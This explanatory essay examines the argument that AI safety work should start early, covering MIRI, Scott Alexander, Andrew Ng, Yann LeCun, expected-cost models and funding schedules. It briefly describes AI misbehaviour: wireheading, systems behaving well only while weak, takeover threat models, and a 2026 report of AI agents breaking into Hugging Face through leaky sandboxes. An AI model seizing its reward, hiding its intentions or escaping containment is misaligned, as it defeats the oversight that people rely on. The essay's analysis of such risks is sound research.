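# Starting AI Safety Work Early or Late: The Asymmetry Argument

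## The argument and where it comes from

According to the asymmetry argument, people should start work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) early, because starting too late could be much worse than starting too early. If the dangers turn out to be easy to avert, people who began years ahead will have wasted some money and effort. If the dangers are hard to avert but enough work would do it, a few years' delay may determine whether a catastrophe happens. Nobody yet knows which is true, so it is better to risk the smaller loss. It is also possible that no amount of work would help, in which case the starting date would not affect the outcome.

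AI safety work is research, engineering and policy that aims to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses the word a little more broadly, for a system that behaves according to the values of a particular person or institution, or of humanity as a whole. Capability research makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. It overlaps with safety work, since training a chatbot to follow instructions can make it both more useful and less abusive. The asymmetry argument is only about when to start safety work, while capability research continues either way.

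"Early" and "late" are most naturally measured against the date by which people need a solution. A start is late if the remaining work will take longer than the time left before that date. Both lengths are uncertain. AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect on the world, bear only on the time left, so two people with the same timeline can still disagree about whether it is already late.

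### The MIRI statement

A compact version of the argument appeared in 2015 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was then doing mathematical research on alignment. The post began with four claims by Nate Soares of MIRI: that humans have a general ability to do science and engineering, that machines will eventually far surpass them at it, that the goals of such machines would decide the future, and that the machines will do harm unless people work specifically on safety. MIRI admitted that these claims don't supply a date, and the earlier the work starts, the greater the risk that it goes in the wrong direction. MIRI still argued against waiting until human-level machines are closer, because starting too late would be "much worse" than starting too early.

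MIRI did not quantify the downside of starting early or of starting late. It mentioned in passing that early work attracts researchers, then moved on to its main subject, the chance that AI progress will speed up once machines can do research.

The word "asymmetry" appears in MIRI's list of frequently asked questions, which Rob Bensinger last updated in September 2016. MIRI listed "risk asymmetry", in a single line, as one of five reasons to treat the problem as urgent. The other four were that hardly anyone was working on it, that it looked hard and might be difficult to split among many researchers, that AI might arrive sooner than people expect, and that clear signs of its arrival might come too late to help. The asymmetry depends heavily on these other reasons. If a thousand researchers could solve alignment in the final year, a late start would do very little harm. MIRI's *Why AI Safety?*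 argues that alignment could prove "many times harder than AI itself", so early research deserves priority, provided that researchers can find relevant problems to study.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 under another name. It relied on donations for this kind of work, so it was not a neutral judge of the question. That is a reason to look for the supporting argument in other sources too.

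### Alexander's five steps

The fullest version from the same year came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, in *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. A commenter had challenged him to give the short case for taking AI risk seriously. He gave it in five steps and attached a confidence to each:

1. Humanity will eventually create human-level AI, unless it destroys itself first (above 95%).
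2. Progress will then carry on to AI far above the human level (above 95%).
3. Such AI will eventually overpower humanity, so that human survival depends on its goals being compatible with ours (above 95%).
4. Research that people can do now will improve the chances of getting those goals right (about 50%).
5. Since people can start now, they probably should, because it is unwise to wait until the need is obvious (about 50%).

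If each figure is conditional on the steps before it, multiplying them gives a probability of roughly one in five for the whole chain. Alexander did not do this calculation, and his last step is more advice than prediction, so the product has limited meaning. Still, he evidently thought the timing was the weak part of the argument, since he was close to undecided about it but nearly sure of the danger. His commenters had similar views. Hardly any disputed the danger, but many saw no point in worrying about it yet.

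They also made a good comparison with computer hacking. If Alan Turing had set out to solve it in 1945, he might have told people to keep their punch cards in a locked box, out of reach of German spies. Safety research done in 2015 might look no better in hindsight.

Alexander conceded that the answer was "maybe" not, but he thought the comparison mistook the task. The aim in 2015 was to find out what kind of problem this is, not to write code for a machine of 2075, and some features of the problem hold for very broad classes of machine. One of his examples was wireheading, in which a system that learns from rewards takes control of the reward signal and stops pursuing the task. Any system that learns from rewards could in principle do this, so a researcher can study the problem without knowing the machine's design. He compared this work to physics. If the fate of the Earth somehow required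 a faster-than-light ship by 2120, and engineers reached near-light speed only in 2100, they would be glad that somebody had already worked out relativity.

Alexander gave three reasons not to leave the rest to later researchers, even though they will have better models of AI. The first two were that a system might behave well only while it is weak and that the step from human-level to superhuman AI might be very short. The third was lack of time. AI researchers in a survey had predicted human-level AI in 2040, which left 25 years, and philosophers had by then spent 345 years on Pascal's Wager without finding a general solution.

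He asked only for more philosophers, mathematicians, neuroscientists and AI researchers to think about the problem, not for all of civilisation's resources to be spent on it. He suspected that even money was no longer the main shortage after Elon Musk donated $10 million. He noted that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from a single fight as anyone had ever spent on AI risk. At that level of spending, the "waste" side of the asymmetry was tiny, so it was easy to say that an early start costs little.

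### Parallel statements

The idea predates 2015. In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a discovery as making information available earlier than it otherwise would be. This is worth little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, because later people or machines will be better equipped to answer them, but it is worth a lot for AI safety. *Superintelligence 29*, from a reading group on the book, summarizes the conclusion that people should work on time-sensitive problems before timeless ones.

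Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the argument a well-known analogy. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he asks readers to imagine that astronomers detect a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. The right time to start depends on both when the danger comes and how long a solution takes, and nobody can say in advance how long that will be.

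The asteroid comparison is fair on that point, but it favors early work in another way. Astronomers would know when the asteroid was due and roughly what sort of object they had to deflect. With AI, people dispute both when the machine will arrive and what it will be like, so waiting might teach researchers a good deal. Critics of early work have mostly focused on this difference.

### Mars and the turbojet

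Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most famous objection in early 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence*, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it’s just not productive to work on that right now". In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom" while a real problem, job losses, needed attention.

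Ng's joke contains two objections, that the danger is far off and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such views, lists them separately, and they deserve separate answers. Distance by itself proves little. Yampolskiy and Russell both reply that safety mechanisms may take even longer to develop than the AI does. Russell thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. The second objection is more serious, and it challenges the fourth of Alexander's steps, which he himself put at about 50%.

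A commenter in the *Superintelligence 29* discussion found Ng's position "somewhat reasonable" for technical work, but pointed out that while overpopulation on Mars would be obvious, the point at which AI safety becomes a workable problem might not be. The problem might also become workable only after it is too late for the work to help.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, told reporters in Paris in June 2023 that talking about AI safety today is like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet invented. Kahn (2023) reported the remark in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, and Fortune (2023) quotes him directly: "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" A year later he changed the date to 1925. In posts that appear in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, he added that researchers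 need at least the hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before anyone urgently works out how to control machines smarter than humans.

LeCun said in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering on real machines. TIME's editor inserted a note about the harm done by that trial and error. The history of the jet supports waiting only if early failures of advanced AI would be like early crashes, terrible for those involved but survivable for everyone else. Alexander and MIRI deny that they would be.

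LeCun also told the Paris reporters that developers would almost completely abandon large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, within a few years. More than three years later, these models are still the main systems in use. If he had been right, much of the safety research on them would have been wasted, and he could have cited it as a good example of the drawback of starting early.

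The economist Robin Hanson has made a more careful case for waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gave two general reasons for delay. People will know more later, and if they save resources now, they will have more to work with then. He said that one should expect to wait on most problems until they appear in some substantial form, but that there can be exceptions, and he thought the dispute came down to whether AI is one. That seems right, and the asymmetry argument is best understood as an attempt to show that AI is an exception.

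### Two arguments that resemble it

The case for starting safety work early is separate from the case for slowing AI down. A slowdown pushes back the date by which people need a solution, whereas an early start brings the work forward, and a person can favour either without the other. Ng and LeCun, who made the two best-known jokes about premature safety research, were by 2023 in favour of more of that research but against a pause in AI development. When an open letter that year called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, they recorded a discussion opposing it. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng said that "doubling down on AI safety and aligning AI" seemed more constructive to him than a blanket pause, and LeCun agreed.

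The asymmetry argument requires a danger of appreciable probability and work that would reduce it. It is therefore narrower than the claim that any conceivable danger justifies precaution. That claim resembles Pascal's Wager, in which a large enough stake outweighs any improbability, and it would justify work on Martian overpopulation as readily as work on AI. If Alexander's fourth step is false and nothing done now will help, the asymmetry argument fails, however terrible the danger. Evidence can therefore refute it in a way that it can't refute a general appeal to caution.

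### What "early" means in late 2026

In 2015, Ng placed evil AI hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, and in 2023 LeCun could still speak of a machine that nobody had invented. But in July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing them. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable" and blames leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test a system. If he is right, containing present-day agents is ordinary engineering, and that work is already late because the developers needed it in July. Whether starting now is early remains an open question only for machines well beyond today's.

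Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are far apart. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a panel's forecasts for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives this century, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The superforecasters put the chance of it arriving this century at 80%. For a nearer milestone, AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the median was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the general public.

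These dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred, superforecasters most of all. Errors over 18 months don't establish how far to shift a forecast for 2047, but their direction weakens the case for relying on having two decades.

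At the short end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) wrote in November that they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. This milestone is narrower than the panel's, which partly explains the 20-year gap between the two forecasts. In 2016, MIRI broadly accepted a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2048. It now says it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

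Whether a start is early or late therefore depends on whose date turns out to be right. A ten-year research programme that begins in December 2026 finishes in 2036. That is eleven years before the superforecasters' median date and nine years after Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman researcher.

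## The argument as a comparison of expected costs

A twenty-year disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive might seem a good reason to put off deciding when to start. The asymmetry argument says otherwise, because people can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes without knowing which one they are about to make. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, and the loss would be enormous.
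2. There is an appreciable chance that the danger is hard but solvable, so that people can avert it and are more likely to do so if they start early.
3. In that case, an early start raises the chance of success by an appreciable amount.
4. An early start costs little compared with the catastrophe.
5. Early work does not itself make a catastrophe much more likely.
6. People have to choose a starting date before they know how hard the problem is.

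Short statements of the argument usually leave out the fifth premise. MIRI's admission that early work may go in the wrong direction concerns the third premise, because misdirected work achieves less than people hoped but does not increase the danger. Work that does increase the danger is a separate and much more serious problem for the argument.

### Two choices and three cases

The premises leave two choices and three cases:

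| | Easy | Hard but solvable | Unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start early** | No catastrophe, but the early work was unnecessary | Catastrophe less likely, at the price of the early work | Catastrophe, and the early work was useless |
| **Start late** | No catastrophe and no waste | Catastrophe more likely | Catastrophe, but no waste |

Starting late is slightly better in the first and third columns, but starting early is much better in the middle one. Since neither option is at least as good as the other in every column, choosing between them requires either probabilities for the columns or a rule that works without them.

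The simplest such rule is to compare the worst outcomes, which favours a late start. Whether people start early or late, the worst outcome is that the problem is unsolvable, and those who started early have also spent resources on the work.

Minimising the worst regret is a rule that fits the argument better. Regret is how much more a choice costs in a given case than the better choice would have. Let *c* be the extra cost of starting early, *L* the loss from a catastrophe, and *d* the rise in the chance of success if the problem is hard but solvable. Starting early has a regret of *c* if the problem is easy or unsolvable, and starting late has a regret of *d·L* − *c* if it is hard but solvable. Each choice has zero regret in the remaining cases. Starting early has the smaller worst regret whenever *d·L* is more than twice *c*.

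This rule is close to what people mean when they say it is better to waste some money than to lose everything. It has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of how likely the hard but solvable case is, but its advice is therefore the same whether that probability is one in three or one in a trillion. That makes it as indiscriminate as a general appeal to caution, so a defender of early safety work who wants to treat AI differently from overpopulation on Mars has to take the probabilities into account.

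### The condition for starting early

Let *p* be the chance of the hard but solvable case and *u* the chance of the unsolvable one. Suppose that after a late start, the chance of catastrophe in the hard but solvable case is *h*. An early start lowers it to *h* − *d*. The expected costs are then:

Start late: *p·h·L* + *u·L*

Start early: *c* + *p*·(*h* − *d*)·*L* + *u·L*

Starting early has the lower expected cost when *p·d·L* is greater than *c*. Both *h* and *u* cancel when one expected cost is subtracted from the other, so two people can disagree a great deal about the overall chance of catastrophe and still agree about when to start. Someone who is sure that the problem is easy would set *p* near zero, as would someone who is sure that it is unsolvable, so the argument gives neither of them a reason to start early.

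Early work might also cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. If it raises the overall chance of catastrophe by *q*, it adds *q·L* to the expected cost of starting early. The full condition is:

*p·d·L* > *c* + *q·L*

Suppose, for illustration, an early programme costs $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Let *p* be 0.3 and *d* only 0.01, so that in the hard but solvable case the early start turns one failure in a hundred into a success. If *q* is zero, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.01 × $100 trillion, or $300 billion, which is 150 times the programme's cost. How hard the problem actually is needs separate treatment.

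Even if 99% of the early work missed its target and *d* fell to 0.0001, the expected gain would still be $3 billion, which is $1 billion more than the cost. MIRI's concession about misdirected work therefore weakens the argument only slightly, at least with numbers like these.

The figure for *L* is low for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, $100 trillion is equivalent to 10 million lives. The lives of all 340 million or so Americans would be worth $3.4 quadrillion, 34 times as much. By the same reckoning, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year of US economic output per person. As a rough check, Jones notes that the United States gave up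 nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he does not suggest that this was the right amount.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much to spend, not when to start, but his rule has the same structure as the condition above. He multiplies the effectiveness of the spending by the size of the risk and the value of life. If any of the three is close to zero, so is the recommended spending. Gilson (2026) reports that the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, but was zero in about a third of them because the risk was negligible or nothing would reduce it.

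Those percentages look too high by Jones's own figures. In his baseline case, the optimal spending rate is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or almost 1.6 years of GDP in total. Yet he values removing all the risk that spending can remove at only 0.6 years of GDP. His value of life is more reliable for estimating *L* than his optimal rate is for setting a budget.

### Large stakes on both sides

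Now let *q* be 0.004, so that early work causes a catastrophe in four cases out of a thousand. That adds $400 billion to the expected cost of starting early, bringing it to $402 billion. The expected gain is $300 billion, so starting late is better by $102 billion. Starting late becomes the better choice when *q* rises above a value just below 0.003, which is almost exactly *p·d*.

Rearranging the condition shows why:

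(*p·d* − *q*)·*L* > *c*

When *L* is very large, the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the bracket is positive. If it is, almost any budget is worth paying. If it is negative, the argument fails for every value of *L*, and raising *L* makes the early start look worse. The asymmetry requires that an early start risk only money, while a late start risks catastrophe. Pointing out how terrible a catastrophe would be isn't enough, since anyone who thinks early safety research will help developers build dangerous systems sooner can point to the same catastrophe.

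The two decision rules can disagree here. Suppose that half of all possible worlds would have been easy, and that all the harm from early work falls in those worlds. Early work then raises the chance of catastrophe in them by 0.008, and the worst regret from starting early is $802 billion. The worst regret from starting late is still $998 billion, so a person minimising regret would start early even though the expected cost of doing so is $102 billion higher. Minimising regret does not account for the harmful case being more likely than the helpful one, which seems a good reason to prefer expected costs once *q* is more than negligible.

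Starting early could bring a different large loss if it includes slowing AI down. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because people would also die during a delay. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. His calculation means that a policy of delay can't be assumed to have the small *c* of a research programme, but it is no objection to safety research that leaves AI development unchanged.

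### Adding work and moving work

The comparison so far assumes that the $2 billion comes from outside the field and that later safety work goes ahead as before. The argument supports adding early work in this way far more easily than it supports spending a fixed safety budget earlier, which would leave less for later work.

Suppose a fund would lower the chance of catastrophe by *a* if spent now and by *b* if spent in ten years. If *L* is the loss from the catastrophe, spending now is better when *a·L* is greater than *b·L*. *L* cancels, so the choice depends only on whether *a* is greater than *b*. A funder who spends too early gives up later work that might have averted the catastrophe, so doing so is no longer a minor mistake compared with spending too late.

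In the example, spending $2 billion now lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.003. If spending the same sum in ten years would lower it by 0.004, spending it now instead loses $100 billion in expectation, even though doing the same work now with money from outside AI safety would gain $298 billion. Interest makes the loss larger, because $2 billion invested at 5% a year grows to about $3.3 billion in ten years.

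The difference between *a* and *b* could be large. In a 2014 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord used the term "nearsightedness" to mean that people know less about what a distant threat will require than about a close one. A researcher might spend a decade on the wrong risk, on the wrong approach to it, or on something that others would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He also thought that effort spent on attracting people and money, or on finding a better direction, could be worth ten times as much if it came early.

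Uncertainty about when AI will arrive is a reason to do some of the research now. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, defines the value of an extra unit of work as the chance of facing a problem multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it. If nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, he expects each doubling of the total work to add about the same chance of success. An extra unit is then worth most when the total is small, as it will be if AI comes soon. In that case, only people who are working now can add to the total.

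Cotton-Barratt surveyed researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he and Ord worked. Their median estimates were that AI within 20 years was 0.22 times as likely as AI in the five decades after that, that work on the early scenario would be 1.5 times as well aimed, and that the later scenario would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work was about three times as valuable if it addressed the early scenario.

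This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. In a second model, where today's work attracts more work in proportion, the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable as the early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and warned that using a different researcher's estimates could reverse the conclusion. Forecasts have also changed since 2015. If AI by 2035 is now as likely as AI in the following five decades, and the other estimates are unchanged, the early scenario is 15 times as valuable as the later one in the first model and 3 times as valuable in the second.

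*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a case in which work is only moved earlier or later. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.) A single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk, about $4 billion, and can spend it on research or on influence over AI developers, or invest it. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, in which the first efforts raise it little, further ones raise it a lot, and the last ones raise it little again. Under the best schedule, the funder generally spends between 5% and 35% of the capital each year in the 2020s, while actual funders were spending at most 3%.

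However, the best schedule was usually only 5% to 15% better than spending the investment returns each year and leaving the capital alone. In the same model, a funder who starts with 50% more money is about 22% more likely to succeed, and one with ten times as much is about twice as likely. Ideal timing of a fixed fund is therefore worth about as much as having a tenth to a third more money. That is useful, but much smaller than the 150-to-1 return in the example of added work.

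A harder problem called for faster spending only when AGI was expected soon. With AGI expected around 2030, the best rate was about 35% a year for a hard problem and 25% for an easy one. With AGI expected around 2050, it was only about 5% for a hard problem and 15% for an easy one. This is probably because a funder with a hard problem and plenty of time does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. A funder with a fixed budget should therefore mostly wait when the problem is hard and the deadline is distant, even though the asymmetry argument sounds most persuasive in that case.

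These results depend heavily on the model. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a model in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is coming soon. It describes this model as wrong but possibly still right in the ways that matter.

Money also differs from labour in that it can be saved. A funder can invest $1 million and spend more later, but a researcher who doesn't work on safety in 2027 can't do two years' work in 2028. She can spend the year learning something useful instead, which is Ord's case for early self-improvement. For people who are ready to do the work, then, starting early mostly adds to the total work done rather than moving it to an earlier date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, skilled people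 will be scarcer than money, so researchers who can start immediately should concentrate on that possibility. Funders can probably do more good if it happens around 2035, when there will have been time to build organisations able to use their money. Forethought also warns that putting off all the work for later scenarios has drawbacks.

*L* is large whether automation comes in 2027 or 2035, but Forethought's estimates imply that it is larger in 2035. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 scenario, mainly because a fast transition makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. A researcher would therefore need to cut the risk of takeover by up to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as a one-point cut in the 2035 scenario.

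### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Critics object that because *L* multiplies everything else, a large enough *L* would justify almost anything. Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging have the same weakness. In Pascal's mugging, a story named by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an immense reward in return. However little you believe him, he can raise the promised reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

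On Slate Star Codex, Alexander listed the underlying puzzle among the unsolved problems of AI design, because anyone could control a machine that maximised expected value by making a sufficiently extravagant threat. He wrote that most quick fixes open loopholes elsewhere. But he dismissed the charge that AI safety work is itself a case of Pascal's wager. He asked his critics what better use they had for the resources, which was the point of his comparison with Mayweather's fight.

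That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the field was taking too much. It doesn't answer the objection, though, because handing over a wallet is also a small loss. It is also out of date, since the fund in Cook and Corlouer's model was already $4 billion. And the cost of a programme depends on what the money would otherwise have funded. If the $2 billion would have gone to a health programme that saves a life for every $5,000, the cost is 400,000 lives. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the equivalent of the $100 trillion in the example, safety work with a *p·d* of 0.003 would save only 30,000 lives in expectation, so the health programme would be the better choice. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the expected saving is 24 million lives, and safety work is much the better choice.

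A stronger reply is that the probabilities in AI safety aren't tiny in the relevant sense. Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* points out that people use "very small" both for 1% and for numbers like one divided by a tower of powers of three more than seven trillion levels high. Ordinary expected-value reasoning works well enough for probabilities like 1%, but people get into trouble when they apply it to numbers as small as the second.

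Defenders of early work have to show that the work would change the outcome, and a high chance of catastrophe doesn't show this. A common defence is that AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because the chance of catastrophe is high. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* refutes this with a story in which God will toss a coin to send everyone to heaven or hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that paying him makes any difference is still negligible. The expected-cost calculation gives the same result, since *h* and *u* cancelled and left *p·d*.

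Commenters on the post objected that this depends on who is choosing. If $2 billion pays for 10,000 years of research at $200,000 each, and together they lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.003, then one researcher's year lowers it by about one part in 3.3 million. A person might reasonably find those odds too long to plan a career around. But if every potential researcher declined for that reason, humanity would give up the whole 0.003 reduction, which is far from negligible. The mugger's case is different because there small contributions don't add up to a large one.

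The same difficulty affects attempts to solve the general problem philosophers call fanaticism, which is giving too much weight to tiny chances of astronomical gain. *High risk, low reward* cites Monton (2019) and Smith (2014) on this worry. One natural remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold. But a threshold of one in a million would exclude each researcher's year in the example, even though the programme as a whole would count in full. A threshold is sensible only if it applies to the programme, and people can disagree about where one programme ends and another begins.

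*High risk, low reward* also challenges the assumption that *L* is astronomical. In its simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, the expected future beyond this century is worth only four centuries, because humanity is unlikely to last much longer. Removing all of this century's risk gains one extra century's worth of value, since the later risks remain. The gain is still modest if later centuries are more valuable but the risk stays that high. Even if value rises with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about four and a half times the present century. The figures become astronomical again if the risk is high now and will soon fall to almost nothing. Some people expect advanced AI to cause such a fall, but the paper finds the general hypothesis that risk will follow this pattern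 poorly supported.

The argument for early work doesn't need astronomical figures. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, of the kind governments already use, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They think a prominent argument from the value of future generations goes too far, because it would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and a democratic government couldn't base its policy on it.

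How small *p·d* can be before the objection applies depends on whose lives *L* includes. For a $2 billion programme with *q* at zero, and with each life valued at $10 million, the break-even points are:

| Lives lost | *L* | Smallest *p·d* that justifies $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100 trillion | 1 in 50,000 |
| Everyone in the United States | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Everyone alive | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 40 million |
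| A trillion future people | $10 quintillion | 1 in 5 billion |

If the chance that early work makes the difference is above one in 50,000, the work is worth its cost by ordinary standards, unless the money has a much better use. Between one in 50,000 and one in 40 million, the case depends on valuing many or all of the people now alive at the American rate, and someone who distrusts any chance below one in a million would reject it in the lower part of that range. Below one in 40 million, only future generations can justify the cost, and the comparison with Pascal is fair. With *p* at 0.3, that would require a *d* of less than one in 12 million. Someone who agrees with Ng that no useful work is possible yet might accept a *d* that low, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance that $2 billion of research makes the difference in the hard but solvable case would be far higher.

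Very small probabilities cause a further problem. Cohen's *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety* raises it against warnings about AI generally, calling them speculation and arguing that equally plausible stories point the other way, such as one in which AI brings utopia and people should hurry to build it. This objection is weaker when there is evidence that a particular piece of work helps. But if *p·d* is one in a billion, nobody can know that *q* isn't two in a billion, and a larger *L* makes the choice matter more without showing which of the two is greater.

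## How hard the problem might be

The hardest quantity to estimate in the expected-cost comparison is *p*, the chance that the problem is hard but solvable. With *d* still at 0.01, the catastrophe at $100 trillion and the programme at $2 billion, starting early has the lower expected cost whenever *p* is above 0.002, or one in 500, provided early work does no harm. If early work has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, *p* has to be above 0.1, and a well-informed person could easily put it lower.

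Whether a problem counts as hard here depends on how much work people will do later. Suppose that alignment takes 50,000 researcher-years. If a late start still leaves room for 100,000, the problem counts as easy, even if researchers struggle with it. If a late start leaves room for 5,000 and an early start adds 10,000, the problem is effectively unsolvable even with the early start. Starting early changes the outcome only when the work required is more than a late start allows but no more than an early start allows.

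### Bumpers, tightropes and waterfalls

In a talk in London in May 2023, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, divided the possible futures into three scenarios. In a "bumper" scenario, named after the rails that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter, people will almost certainly avoid catastrophe whatever they do. In a "waterfall" scenario, they cannot avoid it. In a "tightrope" scenario, the danger is serious, but people can avoid catastrophe if they act carefully.

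In his slides, *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI* (Garfinkel, 2023), he advised people working on these risks to "condition" mostly on the tightrope, or plan as if they knew they were on it. The advice is stronger in Alexander Saeri's write-up of the talk, which Garfinkel skimmed and judged essentially accurate. There, people are told to assume they are on the tightrope "regardless of its probability", because their actions matter in no other scenario.

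Garfinkel distinguished the scenarios by how much protection the world will turn out to need, but did not try to estimate how likely each one was. Better knowledge of safety, better defences against dangerous systems and tighter constraints on developers can partly replace one another. Weak constraints are enough in the bumpers scenario, while the waterfall scenario requires constraints stronger than anyone could impose.

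Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had drawn a similar division two months earlier in its strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its training. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than its makers, so nobody should build one.

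Anthropic reached a different conclusion from Garfinkel. It expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios, but it made plans for all three. If the problem proved easy, Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers with the other risks of powerful AI. If the problem proved unsolvable, it would collect evidence that safety techniques fail and try to get the world's institutions to prevent the development of dangerous systems. It said people should act as though they might be in a pessimistic scenario until there was enough evidence to rule that out, because the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

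This portfolio suited a company that had already decided to build frontier models and argued that safety research required such models. Self-interest explains the warning about appearances less easily, because the warning gives outsiders a reason to distrust a developer's good results.

In June 2023, Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, posted a drawing that replaced the three categories with a continuous scale of difficulty. It ran from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a famously difficult problem in theoretical computer science, to "impossible". Olah thought people should be very uncertain about where AI safety lies on this scale, and he described safety research as gradually covering more of it from the easy end. On this view, there is no single middle case to plan for, and a piece of research is useful if the problem is hard enough to need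 it but not so hard that the research fails anyway.

### What planning for the middle case leaves out

Garfinkel's advice is sound for someone choosing between two safety projects with the same budget. If one lowers the chance of catastrophe in the hard but solvable case by one percentage point and the other by two, the second is better whether *p* is 0.5 or 0.0005, because *p* multiplies both reductions.

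The advice is not enough to decide whether to do either project. With *d* at 0.01, a $2 billion programme has an expected gain of $500 billion if *p* is 0.5, but $500 million if *p* is 0.0005, which is a quarter of its cost. The asymmetry argument needs evidence that we are on the tightrope, and planning for the tightrope doesn't provide any.

Probabilities also matter when projects have different downsides in the other two scenarios. Garfinkel's list of constraints includes licences for AI developers and international limits on who can obtain advanced chips. If the world was safe all along, a research programme wastes only its budget, while these restrictions could hold back a valuable technology for years. Choosing between the two therefore requires some view of how likely the safe world is.

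People may be able to act even in the worst scenarios. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, technical research fails, but people could still avert the catastrophe by not building the machine. AI safety work includes policy, so this problem would be hard but politically solvable.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four main ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable any that would. Each calls for different work. For instance, scientific barriers require people to do very little, while a ban would probably require them to use AI accidents to win support.

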